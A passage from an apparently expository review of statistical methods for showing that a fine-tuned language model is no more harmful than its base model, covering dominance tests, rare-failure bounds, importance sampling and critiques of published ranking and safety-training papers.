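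Alternatively, the developer can choose a checkpoint using one set of prompts and test it on a fresh set. This test needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it involves only one checkpoint, but choosing the checkpoint uses up some of the prompts.

*evalci* reanalysed a public comparison of several language models' average scores and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction. Establishing dominance usually takes more data than comparing averages, so many published evaluations are probably too small to do it.

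### Checking results as they arrive

Generating and scoring tens of thousands of outputs can be expensive, so a developer may want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Ordinary tests do not allow this. Arnold and colleagues simulated checking the results continuously with the bootstrap test by Barrett and Donald and the two tests by Linton and colleagues. All three rejected true dominance more often than their stated error rate allows.

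A confidence sequence solves the problem with a band that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true CDF at every sample size, however often the researcher looks. After n outputs, the half-width of Howard and Ramdas's band is

0.85 √[ (ln ln(e·n) + 8.12) / n ].

This half-width is about twice that of the fixed-sample band, and the ratio grows extremely slowly with n. The number of outputs needed grows with the square of the ratio, so a developer who checks continuously needs about four times as many. An observed gap of 0.02 establishes restricted dominance only after about 76,800 outputs per model, compared with 18,400 for a single check.

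Howard and Ramdas derive a sequential dominance test from these bands, but as printed it can never establish dominance because it requires a clear gap at every possible score, including those above the highest observed score, where both sample CDFs equal 1 and the gap is zero. Restricting the range of scores the test compares fixes this. They also give a more complicated band that is narrower near the ends of the scale. With 20,000 outputs, its half-width is about 0.012 at the score that 5% of outputs fall below, compared with 0.019 for the simpler band.

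If the developer can fix the number of checks in advance, dividing the 5% among them takes far fewer outputs than using a confidence sequence. With five planned checks, an observed gap of 0.02 at the last one is enough after about 26,500 outputs per model. With 50 checks, it takes about 38,000. A confidence sequence is mainly useful when nobody knows in advance how long the evaluation will run or how often someone will check the results.

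Bands are poorly suited to finding violations of dominance. Arnold and colleagues also have a betting test for this, in which the bettor wagers at many thresholds that the fine-tuned model's output will score at or below the threshold while the base model's scores above it. The test combines these bets and rejects dominance if the overall wealth ever reaches 20. In the simulations, tests based on bands for the CDFs were generally far more conservative. On average, the betting test found violations at least as quickly as the best classical tests, even though the classical tests did not control their error rate under continuous checking.

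The betting test also works when both models answer the same prompts, whatever the correlation between their scores. A developer could run it on each new checkpoint, abandon bad ones early, and save the larger sample for a checkpoint that might dominate the base model.

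## What can be said about failures too rare to appear in the sample?

Suppose a developer scores 10,000 independent outputs from a fine-tuned model and finds no severe failures. The true failure rate is unlikely to be much above 3 in 10,000, though it may not be zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The upper bound of 3/n is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They give it as the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for samples of more than 30.

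For a service that produces 10 million outputs a day, a bound of 3 in 10,000 still allows up to 3,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million requires 3 million sampled outputs without a failure.

If the 10,000 outputs consist of ten from each of 1,000 prompts, the safe choice for n is 1,000, because a few dangerous prompts could cause all the failures. The bound is then 0.3% instead of 0.03%.

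The rule of three is also a poor way to compare models. If the base model has no failures in 1,000 outputs and the fine-tuned model has none in 10,000, their bounds are 0.3% and 0.03%, but this difference comes entirely from the sample sizes. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly notes that comparisons of medical interventions based on the rule can be incoherent.

### Comparing two rare failure rates

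To show that fine-tuning has made failures rarer, the developer has to compare the two models directly. With samples of equal size, if the fine-tuned model never fails, the base model must fail at least five times for an exact one-sided test to be significant at the 5% level. If the two failure rates were equal, five failures would all come from the base model 3.1% of the time, but four would do so 6.25% of the time. If the fine-tuned model fails once, the base model must fail at least seven times, and if it fails twice, at least nine.

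If the base model has no failures in the sample, no result from the fine-tuned model can be significantly better. A developer can therefore show an improvement only where the base model's failures appear in the sample.

The table shows how many outputs per model this takes. The last two columns give the number for 80% power.

| Base model's failure rate | Five base failures expected | Fine-tuning removes all failures | Fine-tuning halves the rate |
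|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 6,700 | 37,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | 67,000 | 370,000 |
| 1 in a million | 5 million | 6.7 million | 37 million |

The halving column uses the sample-size formula for the minimum-t test, and an exact test needs slightly more outputs. If the base model fails once in 10,000 outputs and the fine-tuned model fails half as often, 370,000 outputs per model would contain about 37 base failures and 19 fine-tuned ones. With 50,000 outputs per model, the exact test would detect the halving about 12% of the time.

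### Allowing a small margin

A weaker claim is that fine-tuning has not raised the failure rate by more than some margin δ. Medical researchers call this non-inferiority. The null hypothesis is that the fine-tuned model's rate is at least δ above the base model's, and rejecting it establishes the claim.

This is feasible, unlike strict dominance over a continuous scale, because a change big enough to reverse the claim would show up in a large enough sample. If the two models fail equally often, reversing the claim requires changing a fraction δ of the outputs, and a sample several times larger than 1/δ would almost certainly contain some of them.

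If the fine-tuned model has no failures in n outputs, its failure rate is probably below 3/n. Any increase over the base model's rate is then also below 3/n, even if the base model never fails. For a margin of 1 in 10,000, 30,000 outputs without a failure are enough. The test needs more outputs if failures do occur. If both models fail at a rate of 1 in 10,000, showing that fine-tuning has not added another 1 in 10,000 takes about 124,000 outputs per model for 80% power.

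The margin has to be an absolute rate. A relative margin, such as "no more than twice the base model's rate", brings back the original difficulty, because the developer first has to show that the base model's rate is above zero. Even if the fine-tuned model never fails in the sample, showing that its rate is within twice the base model's requires at least three base failures.

The margin should depend on how many outputs people will use and how many additional failures are tolerable. If a service produces 10 million outputs a day and its developer will accept ten more failures a day, the margin is one in a million. Showing that the model meets this margin takes 3 million outputs without a failure. A margin of 1 in 10,000 would allow a tenfold increase from a base rate of 1 in 100,000.

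A margin can also apply to the whole scale, with the claim that F₁(t) ≤ F₀(t) + δ at every threshold. This means that π, the fraction of outputs a researcher would have to set aside to restore dominance, is at most δ. If the fine-tuned model's sample CDF is nowhere above the base model's, confidence bands need about 18,400 outputs per model to establish this for a margin of 0.02, and about 740 million for a margin of 1 in 10,000. A test needs far fewer outputs if it uses the small margin only for the most severe failures and requires a clear improvement, or allows a larger margin, at the other thresholds.

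### Why a test of the mean needs a worst possible score

Failure rates treat all failures as equally bad. Comparing average scores takes severity into account, but no useful test can do this without some limit on how bad a score can be. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that if the possible score distributions include at least one for every mean, and include all mixtures of one another, no valid test of the mean has more power than its significance level. A 5% test would do no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

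The proof resembles the argument against testing strict dominance. Suppose the fine-tuned model's average score is 0.1 higher than the base model's. Replacing one in a million of its outputs with a disaster that scores more than 100,000 points lower would put its average below the base model's, but a sample of 1,000 outputs would almost never contain a disaster. A valid test at the 5% level can therefore detect the original model's improvement at most slightly more than 5% of the time, and this limit falls to 5% as the disasters are made rarer and worse.

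A larger sample does not solve this problem, because for any sample size there is a failure rare enough to be missed and bad enough to reverse the comparison. The ordinary t test has the same problem. For any one distribution with a finite variance, its error rate approaches 5% as the sample grows, but no sample size is large enough to bring the error rate close to 5% for all such distributions at once.

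*Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) shows that, without further restrictions, no finite sample gives a useful upper confidence bound on the mean of a quantity that cannot be negative. Harm is often measured this way, from zero upwards, so a developer could show that average harm is above some level but not that it is below any given level.

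Establishing second-order dominance would also establish that the fine-tuned model's mean score is at least as high as the base model's. No useful test can do this when scores have no lower limit, because a failure too rare to appear in the sample could pull the fine-tuned model's mean below the base model's. No useful test can refute dominance either, because such a failure in the base model could make the fine-tuned model dominate after all.

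Rubrics and classifiers that score harm from 0 to 1 limit how much unseen failures can add to the average harm, but a higher limit requires a larger sample to get a useful bound. Suppose ordinary outputs have a harm of about 0.1 and the worst conceivable output has a harm of 1,000. If 10,000 outputs contain no disasters, the rule of three still allows a disaster rate of up to 0.03%, which could add 0.3 to the average harm. Reducing that to 0.01 would take 300,000 outputs with no disasters. The limit has to come from knowledge of the harm itself, because it can't be estimated from the sample.

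### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Researchers have developed several ways to estimate failure rates too low to measure by counting. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that a prompt may have a measurable probability of producing a failure even if it has never produced one. They call this the prompt's elicitation probability. It can be estimated by sampling many outputs from the prompt, or computed directly if the failure is a specific piece of text.

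Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, suggests that for many distributions −log Q(n) falls as a power of n. Jones and colleagues therefore transform each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithms of their ranks. Extending the line gives an estimate of the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of prompts.

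For example, suppose Q(100) is e⁻¹⁶, or about 1 in 9 million, and Q(1,000) is e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000. The exponent halves when the number of prompts grows tenfold, so the method predicts e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and e⁻², or 14%, for the riskiest of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability of one specified harmful answer to the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, though 72% were within a factor of ten. When they used 1,000 prompts to forecast the chance of at least one such answer across all the prompts, the average error was about a factor of 20. In a smaller experiment that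 sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only about a factor of 1.5, but the experiment covered only substances for which none of 100 prompts had an elicitation probability of 0.5 or more.

The method assumes that the evaluation prompts come from the same population as the deployment prompts, and that the ten riskiest evaluation prompts are far enough into the tail for the straight line to hold. Jones and colleagues tested it for at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as in the evaluation.

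### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the rate of rare failures by sampling from a different distribution q, called the proposal, that produces failures more often than the original distribution p. Each failure counts as p/q, its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the proposal, so a failure that the proposal makes 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average over all samples approaches the true failure rate under p as the number of samples grows, as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the original can.

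In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often small language models with one to four layers would choose a particular next token on random prompts, when the true probability was between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They found the true values with about 4.3 billion random prompts and allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model. One method they proposed favours input tokens that, judging by the model's gradients, make the target token more likely. Another takes a random walk through possible prompts, changing one token at a time.

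For the four-layer model, the random walk's estimates were typically off by a factor of about 5, and the gradient method's by a factor of 7.5. Guessing the same value for every token would have been off by a factor of 14. A developer would probably see larger errors, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which a developer would not have. The task was also artificial, since the tokens in each prompt were drawn independently and each output was a single token.

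A newer paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), estimates how often a given prompt produces a failure when the model is sampled repeatedly. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which makes it less likely to refuse. They sample from this version and reweight the outputs to estimate the original model's failure rate. On 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 outputs per request generally agreed with counts from 10,000 outputs of the original model. They report that 500 outputs are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

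Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the probabilities of much rarer events by training the proposal. They adjust the model's weights to make the event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Most of their tests ask whether a particular token appears anywhere in a short output, because the true probability of that event can be computed accurately even when it is as low as 1 in a billion. For 60 such events on GPT-2 Small, each rarer than 1 in 10 million, 95% of estimates were within about a factor of 15 of the truth. Each estimate used 128 outputs, after a training run that used 38,400.

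The main danger is that the proposal misses a kind of failure. Suppose a model has two kinds of failure, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million, and the proposal raises the first to 10% but leaves the second unchanged. A thousand outputs will contain about 100 failures of the first kind and almost certainly none of the second. The estimate of the total failure probability will look precise but be about half the true value. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights in a sample cannot be used to certify that the proposal covers failures absent from that sample.

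This problem is especially serious when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning removes the first kind of failure and doubles the second, the true failure rate stays the same, but the estimate falls almost to zero.

The base model can be the proposal if it fails more often than the fine-tuned model. Suppose 10,000 base outputs contain 100 failures, and the fine-tuned model is, on average, a thousandth as likely as the base model to produce each one. The estimated failure rate is 1 in 100,000 for the fine-tuned model, compared with 1 in 100 for the base. This estimate shows how far fine-tuning has suppressed the base model's known failures, but it is likely to miss failures that fine-tuning introduced.

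### Estimating a rate without finding a failure

Importance sampling has to find at least one failure, which can be very hard. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy if we treat the outputs as random.

Their alternative, activation extrapolation, uses the model's internal activations just before it chooses a token. In its main version, the researcher splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. About 65,000 real activations then give 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the fraction that would produce the target token. This assumes that the two parts are independent, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. On the four-layer model, the estimates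 were typically off by a factor of about 9, and using many more samples did not make the method as accurate as importance sampling.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that this method tends to overestimate rare probabilities. The paper replaces the independence assumption with multilevel splitting, which approaches the failure in stages. The researcher keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats this with a stricter threshold each time. The estimate is the product of the fractions that pass each stage, so if one in ten passes each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million. The copies come from a distribution fitted to the real activations, so a poor fit in the tails biases the estimate.

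Splitting usually did better than the older method when Parulekar and Liu weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally, but the older method could do better when they weighted underestimates much more heavily. A tendency to overestimate is a reasonable precaution when estimating one model's risk, but in a comparison it could favour the model whose estimate it raises less.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to prompts instead of activations, so the method needs only the model's outputs. The paper estimates how often random strings of tokens make a model produce at least 20,000 tokens. The estimates were 1.3% for GPT-5.4, from 1,900 prompts, and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 3,700 prompts. However, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude, so the filter may explain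 part of the difference.

In four cases where Eshra and colleagues also counted failures directly, the average estimates from splitting fell within the confidence intervals. They did not validate the method for much rarer failures. They also warn that rates for random strings of tokens do not estimate how often users would see the behaviour.

### Are the estimates good enough to rank two models?

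An error that is acceptable when estimating one model's failure rate can be too large when comparing two models, because both estimates have errors. If each estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten, their ratio may be wrong by a factor of 100.

The table shows roughly how often each method would rank two models correctly if the errors are independent, have no consistent direction, and are normally distributed on a log scale.

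| Method | Reported error | Rates differ 2-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, riskiest prompt | Factor of 50 on average | 54% | 63% | 75% |
| Wu and Hilton, random walk | Typically a factor of 5 | 61% | 83% | 97% |
| Yang and colleagues, 128 outputs | 95% within a factor of 15 | 64% | 88% | 99% |

None of these methods can reliably detect a halving at the reported accuracy, since guessing would be right 50% of the time. Importance sampling can do better with more outputs if its proposal distribution covers all the important failures. Some errors may also be similar for a fine-tuned model and its base, and so partly cancel, but the reported figures do not show how much.

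Jones and colleagues tested a related choice by forecasting which of two models would write the prompt most likely to elicit a harmful answer, given a fixed computing budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. They were right 79% of the time when the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100. The two models were generating prompts rather than being tested themselves, but the results are close to those in the table.

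Accurate estimates for individual prompts can still give the wrong ranking if the evaluation leaves out important prompts. Angell and colleagues reworded harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst of 25 rewordings. If users chose equally among all 26 versions, the worst one alone would raise the average to about 6 in 100,000, more than 10 million times the original figure.

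Both models also have to be tested on prompts from the same population. In experiments by Eshra and colleagues, when both models received prompts from the same source, Mistral-7B produced excessively long outputs for 9% of prompts and Nemotron-Nano-9B for 0.9%. But the order reversed when each model received prompts built from its own vocabulary, with 1.9% for Mistral and 54.5% for Nemotron.

Evaluations with a few outputs per prompt can't reliably show which model is more prone to rare failures. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B at first answered fewer harmful requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 outputs per request. After 10,000, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

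A more reliable use of these methods is to find prompts that make a known failure more common, then sample both models on fresh prompts of the same kind and count the failures. If the base model's failure rate on such prompts is 1% instead of 1 in 10,000, detecting a halving of that rate takes about 3,700 outputs per model instead of 370,000. The exact test keeps its usual error rate, but the conclusion applies only to that kind of prompt.

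## What have dominance comparisons of language models found?

Researchers have mostly used stochastic dominance to rank separate language models or to train safer ones. None of the studies below reports a test of whether a fine-tuned model dominates its base model. The closest are a 2024 ranking that includes one fine-tuned model and its base but doesn't report the result for that pair, and a 2026 training method that sets its target relative to the base model's harm scores.

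### Ranking 12 models on instructions

Nitsure and colleagues compared 12 models on the 5,000 test items of Mix-Instruct, a public data set. Each item has an instruction, an expected answer and an output from every model. The models are now old, so the study matters mainly for its method.

Eight automatic metrics measure how well each output matches the expected answer. An output's combined score is the geometric mean of its percentiles on the eight metrics, calculated among the outputs of all 12 models, so the score depends on which models are compared. The score also shrinks the differences between the worst outputs, because an output in the bottom 1% on every metric scores at most 0.01, however bad it is.

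A separate score comes from ChatGPT, which judged the outputs in pairs. By the paper's formula, a model's score on an item is twice its wins minus twice its losses against the other 11 models. Ties add nothing, whether ChatGPT called the two outputs equally good or equally bad, so this score would not show if all 12 models gave dangerous answers to an item.

The table compares three rankings. Mean win rate, which leaderboards such as HELM use, measures how often a model beats the others. The other two rankings use the relative second-order test, which ranks models by their average violation ratio.

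| Model | Mean win rate, automatic metrics | Second-order, automatic metrics | Second-order, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alpaca | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Vicuna | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| ChatGLM | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Koala | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Flan-T5 | 6 | 12 | 11 |
| LLaMA 7B | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| StableLM | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Dolly v2 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| MOSS | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| MPT-7B Instruct | 11 | 9 | 9 |
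| MPT-7B | 12 | 10 | 10 |

The rankings by mean win rate and second-order dominance differ most clearly for Flan-T5. It wins often enough to come sixth by mean win rate, but its worst scores are so low that it comes last in the second-order ranking. Nitsure and colleagues conclude that choosing a model by mean win rate is risky because it ignores how badly a model fails.

The second-order ranking also agrees with ChatGPT's ranking better than mean win rate does. It orders 9 of the 66 pairs of models differently from ChatGPT, while mean win rate orders 16 differently. Much of this advantage comes from Flan-T5. Without it, the counts are 8 and 11 out of 55 pairs. The comparison also favours dominance because the researchers used the second-order method to turn ChatGPT's judgements into a ranking.

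To see how many items a ranking needs, they repeated the comparison with between 100 and 5,000 items, five times at each size, and compared each method's rankings with its own ranking on the full set. Ranking the combined score by second-order dominance gave more stable results than ranking by mean win rate. This doesn't show that it was more accurate, since a method that ignored the data would be perfectly stable.

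Second-order tests for almost dominance gave the same ranking at thresholds of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4, except that Dolly and MOSS swapped places at 0.25. But the rankings count each model's wins over all the others, and the paper reports only the final ranks, not which model beat which.

This matters for MPT-7B and MPT-7B Instruct, which, judging by their names, are a base model and its fine-tuned version. The instruct model places higher than MPT-7B in every ranking in the paper, but it could have done so by beating other models more often, without passing the test against MPT-7B itself. Even passing that test would have shown only almost dominance.

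The printed rule for declaring a win also wrongly divides the bootstrap standard deviation by √n, although that standard deviation already shrinks as n grows. With 5,000 items, this makes the allowance for chance about 71 times too small. If the code follows the printed rule, a model whose true violation ratio is exactly at the threshold would pass about 48% of the time, instead of the intended 0.03%. The rankings would still reflect the violation ratios in the sample, but calling the differences statistically significant would be unjustified.

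### Toxicity in five models

The same paper tested three sizes of Llama 2, MPT-30B and Falcon-40B for toxic language. The researchers took about 10,000 toxic and 10,000 non-toxic prompts from a public collection and sampled ten completions per prompt from each model, or about 200,000 per model. The Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored each completion on six metrics, including insults, threats and identity attacks, once alone and once together with its prompt.

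The table gives the second-order rankings on the combined score, with 1 for the least toxic model.

| Prompts and text scored | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | MPT-30B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts, completion only | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Toxic prompts, prompt and completion | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Non-toxic prompts, completion only | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Non-toxic prompts, prompt and completion | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
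| All prompts, completion only | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| All prompts, prompt and completion | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Nitsure and colleagues point out that larger Llama 2 models were more toxic on the full set of prompts. Both of the last two rows show this, but the pattern depends on the prompts and on the classifier's input. On toxic prompts, Llama 2 70B ranks fourth when the classifier is given only the completion and first when it is also given the prompt.

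When the classifier scores prompts and completions together, Falcon ranks last on the toxic prompts and last on the non-toxic prompts, but second on the two combined. True dominance can't reverse like this, because if another model is no more likely than Falcon to fall below any threshold on each set of prompts, the same must be true of the combined set. Recalculating the percentiles for each set could explain part of the reversal, but it also appears in the rankings built from the separate metrics, which don't use percentiles. A good rank on a mixture of prompts is therefore weak evidence about any one kind of prompt, and a relative rank doesn't imply dominance.

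For the separate metrics, the score is the negative logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability of toxicity. Lowering that probability from 90% to 50% raises the score by 0.6, while lowering it from 1% to 0.1% raises the score by 2.3. Second-order comparisons depend on the size of these differences, so a difference between two harmless completions can affect the result more than a difference between a very toxic completion and a borderline one.

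The reported uncertainty is also doubtful. The bootstrap, as printed, resamples individual scores rather than whole prompts, which can make standard errors much too small. It also resamples each model's scores separately, although all five models completed the same prompts. This usually makes standard errors too large, so the two mistakes partly offset each other, but they may not cancel.

### Testing several scores at once

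A model can improve on each of two scores and still produce fewer outputs that are good on both. Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024) developed a test that accounts for this in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*. One model dominates another on several scores jointly if their outputs can be paired so that the first model's output is at least as good on every score in every pair.

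Suppose each output is either helpful or not, and either harmless or not. Half of the base model's outputs are both helpful and harmless, and the other half are neither. After fine-tuning, half are helpful but harmful, and half are harmless but unhelpful. Helpfulness and harmlessness each have the same distribution as before, so testing them separately would show no difference. But none of the fine-tuned model's outputs are both helpful and harmless, so it doesn't jointly dominate the base model. Anyone who needs answers that are both would prefer the base model.

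The statistic is a violation ratio between 0 and 1, and it comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. Here the penalty for a pair of outputs is high if the first model falls short. The ratio divides the smallest total penalty over all pairings by the equivalent total for differences in both directions. With d scores and n outputs, the estimate's error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d), so with nine scores, halving it could take 512 times as many outputs. Rioux and colleagues therefore add a term that keeps the pairing close to random. The error then shrinks at the usual rate, and halving it takes four times as many outputs.

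One study applied a stochastic dominance test to the 12 Mix-Instruct models, using nine metrics and between 100 and 5,000 items. The test's ranking agreed better with a ranking based on ChatGPT's judgements than did the rankings from two methods that first combine the metrics into one score. One of these methods, the geometric mean of percentiles, ignores dependence between the metrics and came slightly behind. The other accounts for dependence but needed many more items.

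Rioux and colleagues hypothesize that their test does better because it captures dependence between metrics, but their experiment's settings give some reason to doubt this. The experiment penalized a shortfall of z on each metric by log(1 + e^(0.2z)). This penalty is 0.69 if the two outputs are equal, 0.80 if the first is one point worse and 0.60 if it is one point better, so a one-point gain offsets almost all of a one-point loss. If gains and losses offset each other exactly, the total penalty would depend only on each metric's average, and dependence between metrics would make no difference. How close the experiment comes to this depends on the metrics' scales, because a gain offsets much less of an equal loss when the gaps are ten points or more.

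A simple check would be to shuffle each metric's values separately among a model's outputs, which removes the dependence between metrics but keeps each metric's distribution the same. If the ranking still agreed with ChatGPT as well as before, dependence could not be the explanation.

The printed algorithm has the same extra division by √n as the earlier paper, so its claims of significance have the same problem.

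### Training with a dominance constraint

Chittepu and colleagues use dominance as a training target. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), trains a model to be helpful while lowering its harm costs below those of a reference model. Melnyk and colleagues had already trained models towards dominance in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (2024). According to the RAD paper, the earlier method assumes a particular mathematical form for the rewards, while RAD needs only sampled costs.

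The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to follow instructions, and used the result as the reference model. They then trained a reward model and a cost model on BeaverTails, a data set that labels which of two answers is more helpful and which is more harmful. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with the usual KL penalty and a constraint on costs.

Let K₁(p) and K₀(p) be the cost quantiles of the trained model and the reference model. The constraint is

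∫ [K₀(p) − K₁(p)]₊ dp ≥ κ,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Only positive differences count, so the constraint adds up the improvements at percentiles where the trained model is less costly and ignores those where it is more costly. Dominance requires the opposite, that the deteriorations add up to zero, however large or small the improvements are.

The researchers set κ to 10. Suppose training lowers the cost of 99% of outputs by 11 points and raises the cost of the worst 1% by 2,000 points. Averaged over all outputs, the improvements come to 10.9 points, which is above κ, so the model meets the constraint even though its average cost has risen by about 9 points.

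The constraint is also never stricter than a limit on average cost. Leaving out the deteriorations can only make the total larger, so any model that lowers average cost by 10 points meets it. Chittepu and colleagues compare RAD with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits the average. They gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10 because the reference model's average cost was about zero. A model that is better at every percentile meets both constraints or neither.

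The paper proves that the constraint lowers average cost by at least κ if the deteriorations vanish. It says they typically approach zero by the end of training, but it reports the improvements minus the deteriorations, not the deteriorations themselves.

RAD can also give some percentiles more weight. The table shows seven versions, with averages and standard deviations over three training runs. The last four put gradually more weight on higher costs. The last two columns compare each version with Safe RLHF, and a positive number means RAD had lower costs. The paper scales each weighting differently, so only the signs in the last column are comparable between rows.

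| Weighting | Safe responses | Unweighted difference | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | +7.9 ± 11.2 | +7.9 ± 11.2 |
| Around the 90th percentile | 88% | −66.1 ± 46.7 | −3.0 ± 10.9 |
| Highest-cost 10% only | 97% | −12.5 ± 2.8 | +56.6 ± 10.4 |
| Linear | 94% | −7.3 ± 7.6 | −0.5 ± 11.6 |
| Wang | 96% | +5.7 ± 5.0 | +27.9 ± 15.0 |
| Power | 96% | −3.5 ± 6.3 | +9.5 ± 8.7 |
| Exponential | 96% | +8.2 ± 11.0 | +22.2 ± 10.0 |

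The cost model that guided training also classified responses as safe or unsafe. By this measure, 55% of the reference model's responses were safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. All seven versions were much safer than the reference model, but the version with equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF. The best results came from versions that put more weight on high costs, so the benefit probably comes from that weighting and not from the dominance constraint.

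Chittepu and colleagues call the figures in the last two columns "dominance differences", but they don't test dominance. Subtracting the deteriorations from the improvements gives

∫ [K₀(p) − K₁(p)]₊ dp − ∫ [K₁(p) − K₀(p)]₊ dp = ∫ [K₀(p) − K₁(p)] dp,

which is simply the difference in average cost, as the paper acknowledges. A positive figure is compatible with any amount of deterioration at some percentiles, as long as the improvements elsewhere are larger.

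A negative figure is more informative because a model with a higher average cost cannot dominate. The version that weights only the highest-cost 10% of responses had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, so it does not dominate Safe RLHF. But its highest-cost 10% had a lower average cost than Safe RLHF's, so Safe RLHF does not dominate it either. Based on only three training runs, the choice between them seems to depend on how much the evaluator cares about the worst outputs.

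All seven versions had lower average costs and lower weighted costs than the reference model. We would expect this if they dominated the reference, but it doesn't rule out a violation at some threshold. A proper test would be easy at the boundary between safe and unsafe responses, where the gap is at least 33 percentage points and a few dozen outputs per model would be enough. It would be hard in the high-cost tail, because the average for the worst 10% of responses could improve even if the very worst responses became more common.

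On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini judged the RAD models' responses less harmful than the reference model's on 67–77% of prompts and more harmful on 11–25%. This is good evidence that the effects of training carried over to new prompts, but a win rate cannot establish dominance. Suppose a base model scores 1, 2 and 3 on three prompts, and the fine-tuned model scores 1.9, 2.9 and 0.9. The fine-tuned model wins on two of the three, but its sorted scores are 0.9, 1.9 and 2.9, each lower than the base model's corresponding score, so the base model dominates it.

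Much of the same group later returned to limiting average cost. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the model's weights unchanged and choose among its outputs by reward minus a multiple of cost. A limit on average cost needs only one multiple, which a small set of prompts can determine. A full dominance constraint could need a separate multiple for every threshold, which may partly explain why averages remain popular.

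### A held-out test of average harm

An earlier method from an overlapping group has what RAD lacks, a statistical test that the trained model must pass before release. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, call it HC-RLHF. It divides the prompts into two sets, trains a model on one and tests it on the other. The test computes an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost,

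average cost + t · s / √m,

where m is the number of test prompts, s is the standard deviation of the costs and t comes from Student's t distribution. If the bound is at or below a fixed limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may decide to keep the base model. To make a pass more likely, training aims for a stricter limit than the test requires.

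The method guarantees that the probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ, which the developer chooses. As in a test of non-dominance, the new model is presumed to fail until the data show otherwise, so too little data leads to no release. The proof assumes that the sample average is normally distributed and that users' prompts come from the same population as the test prompts. As with any t test on averages, the bound can be wrong if disastrous outputs are too rare to appear in the sample.

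The guarantee doesn't compare the fine-tuned model with its base model. Suppose the limit is 0, the base model's average cost is −20 and the fine-tuned model's is −5. The fine-tuned model can pass easily even though fine-tuning has made it more harmful. The test could instead use the difference between the two models' costs on each prompt, with a limit of zero. A pass would then show that fine-tuning had lowered average harm, but not that it had lowered harm throughout the distribution.

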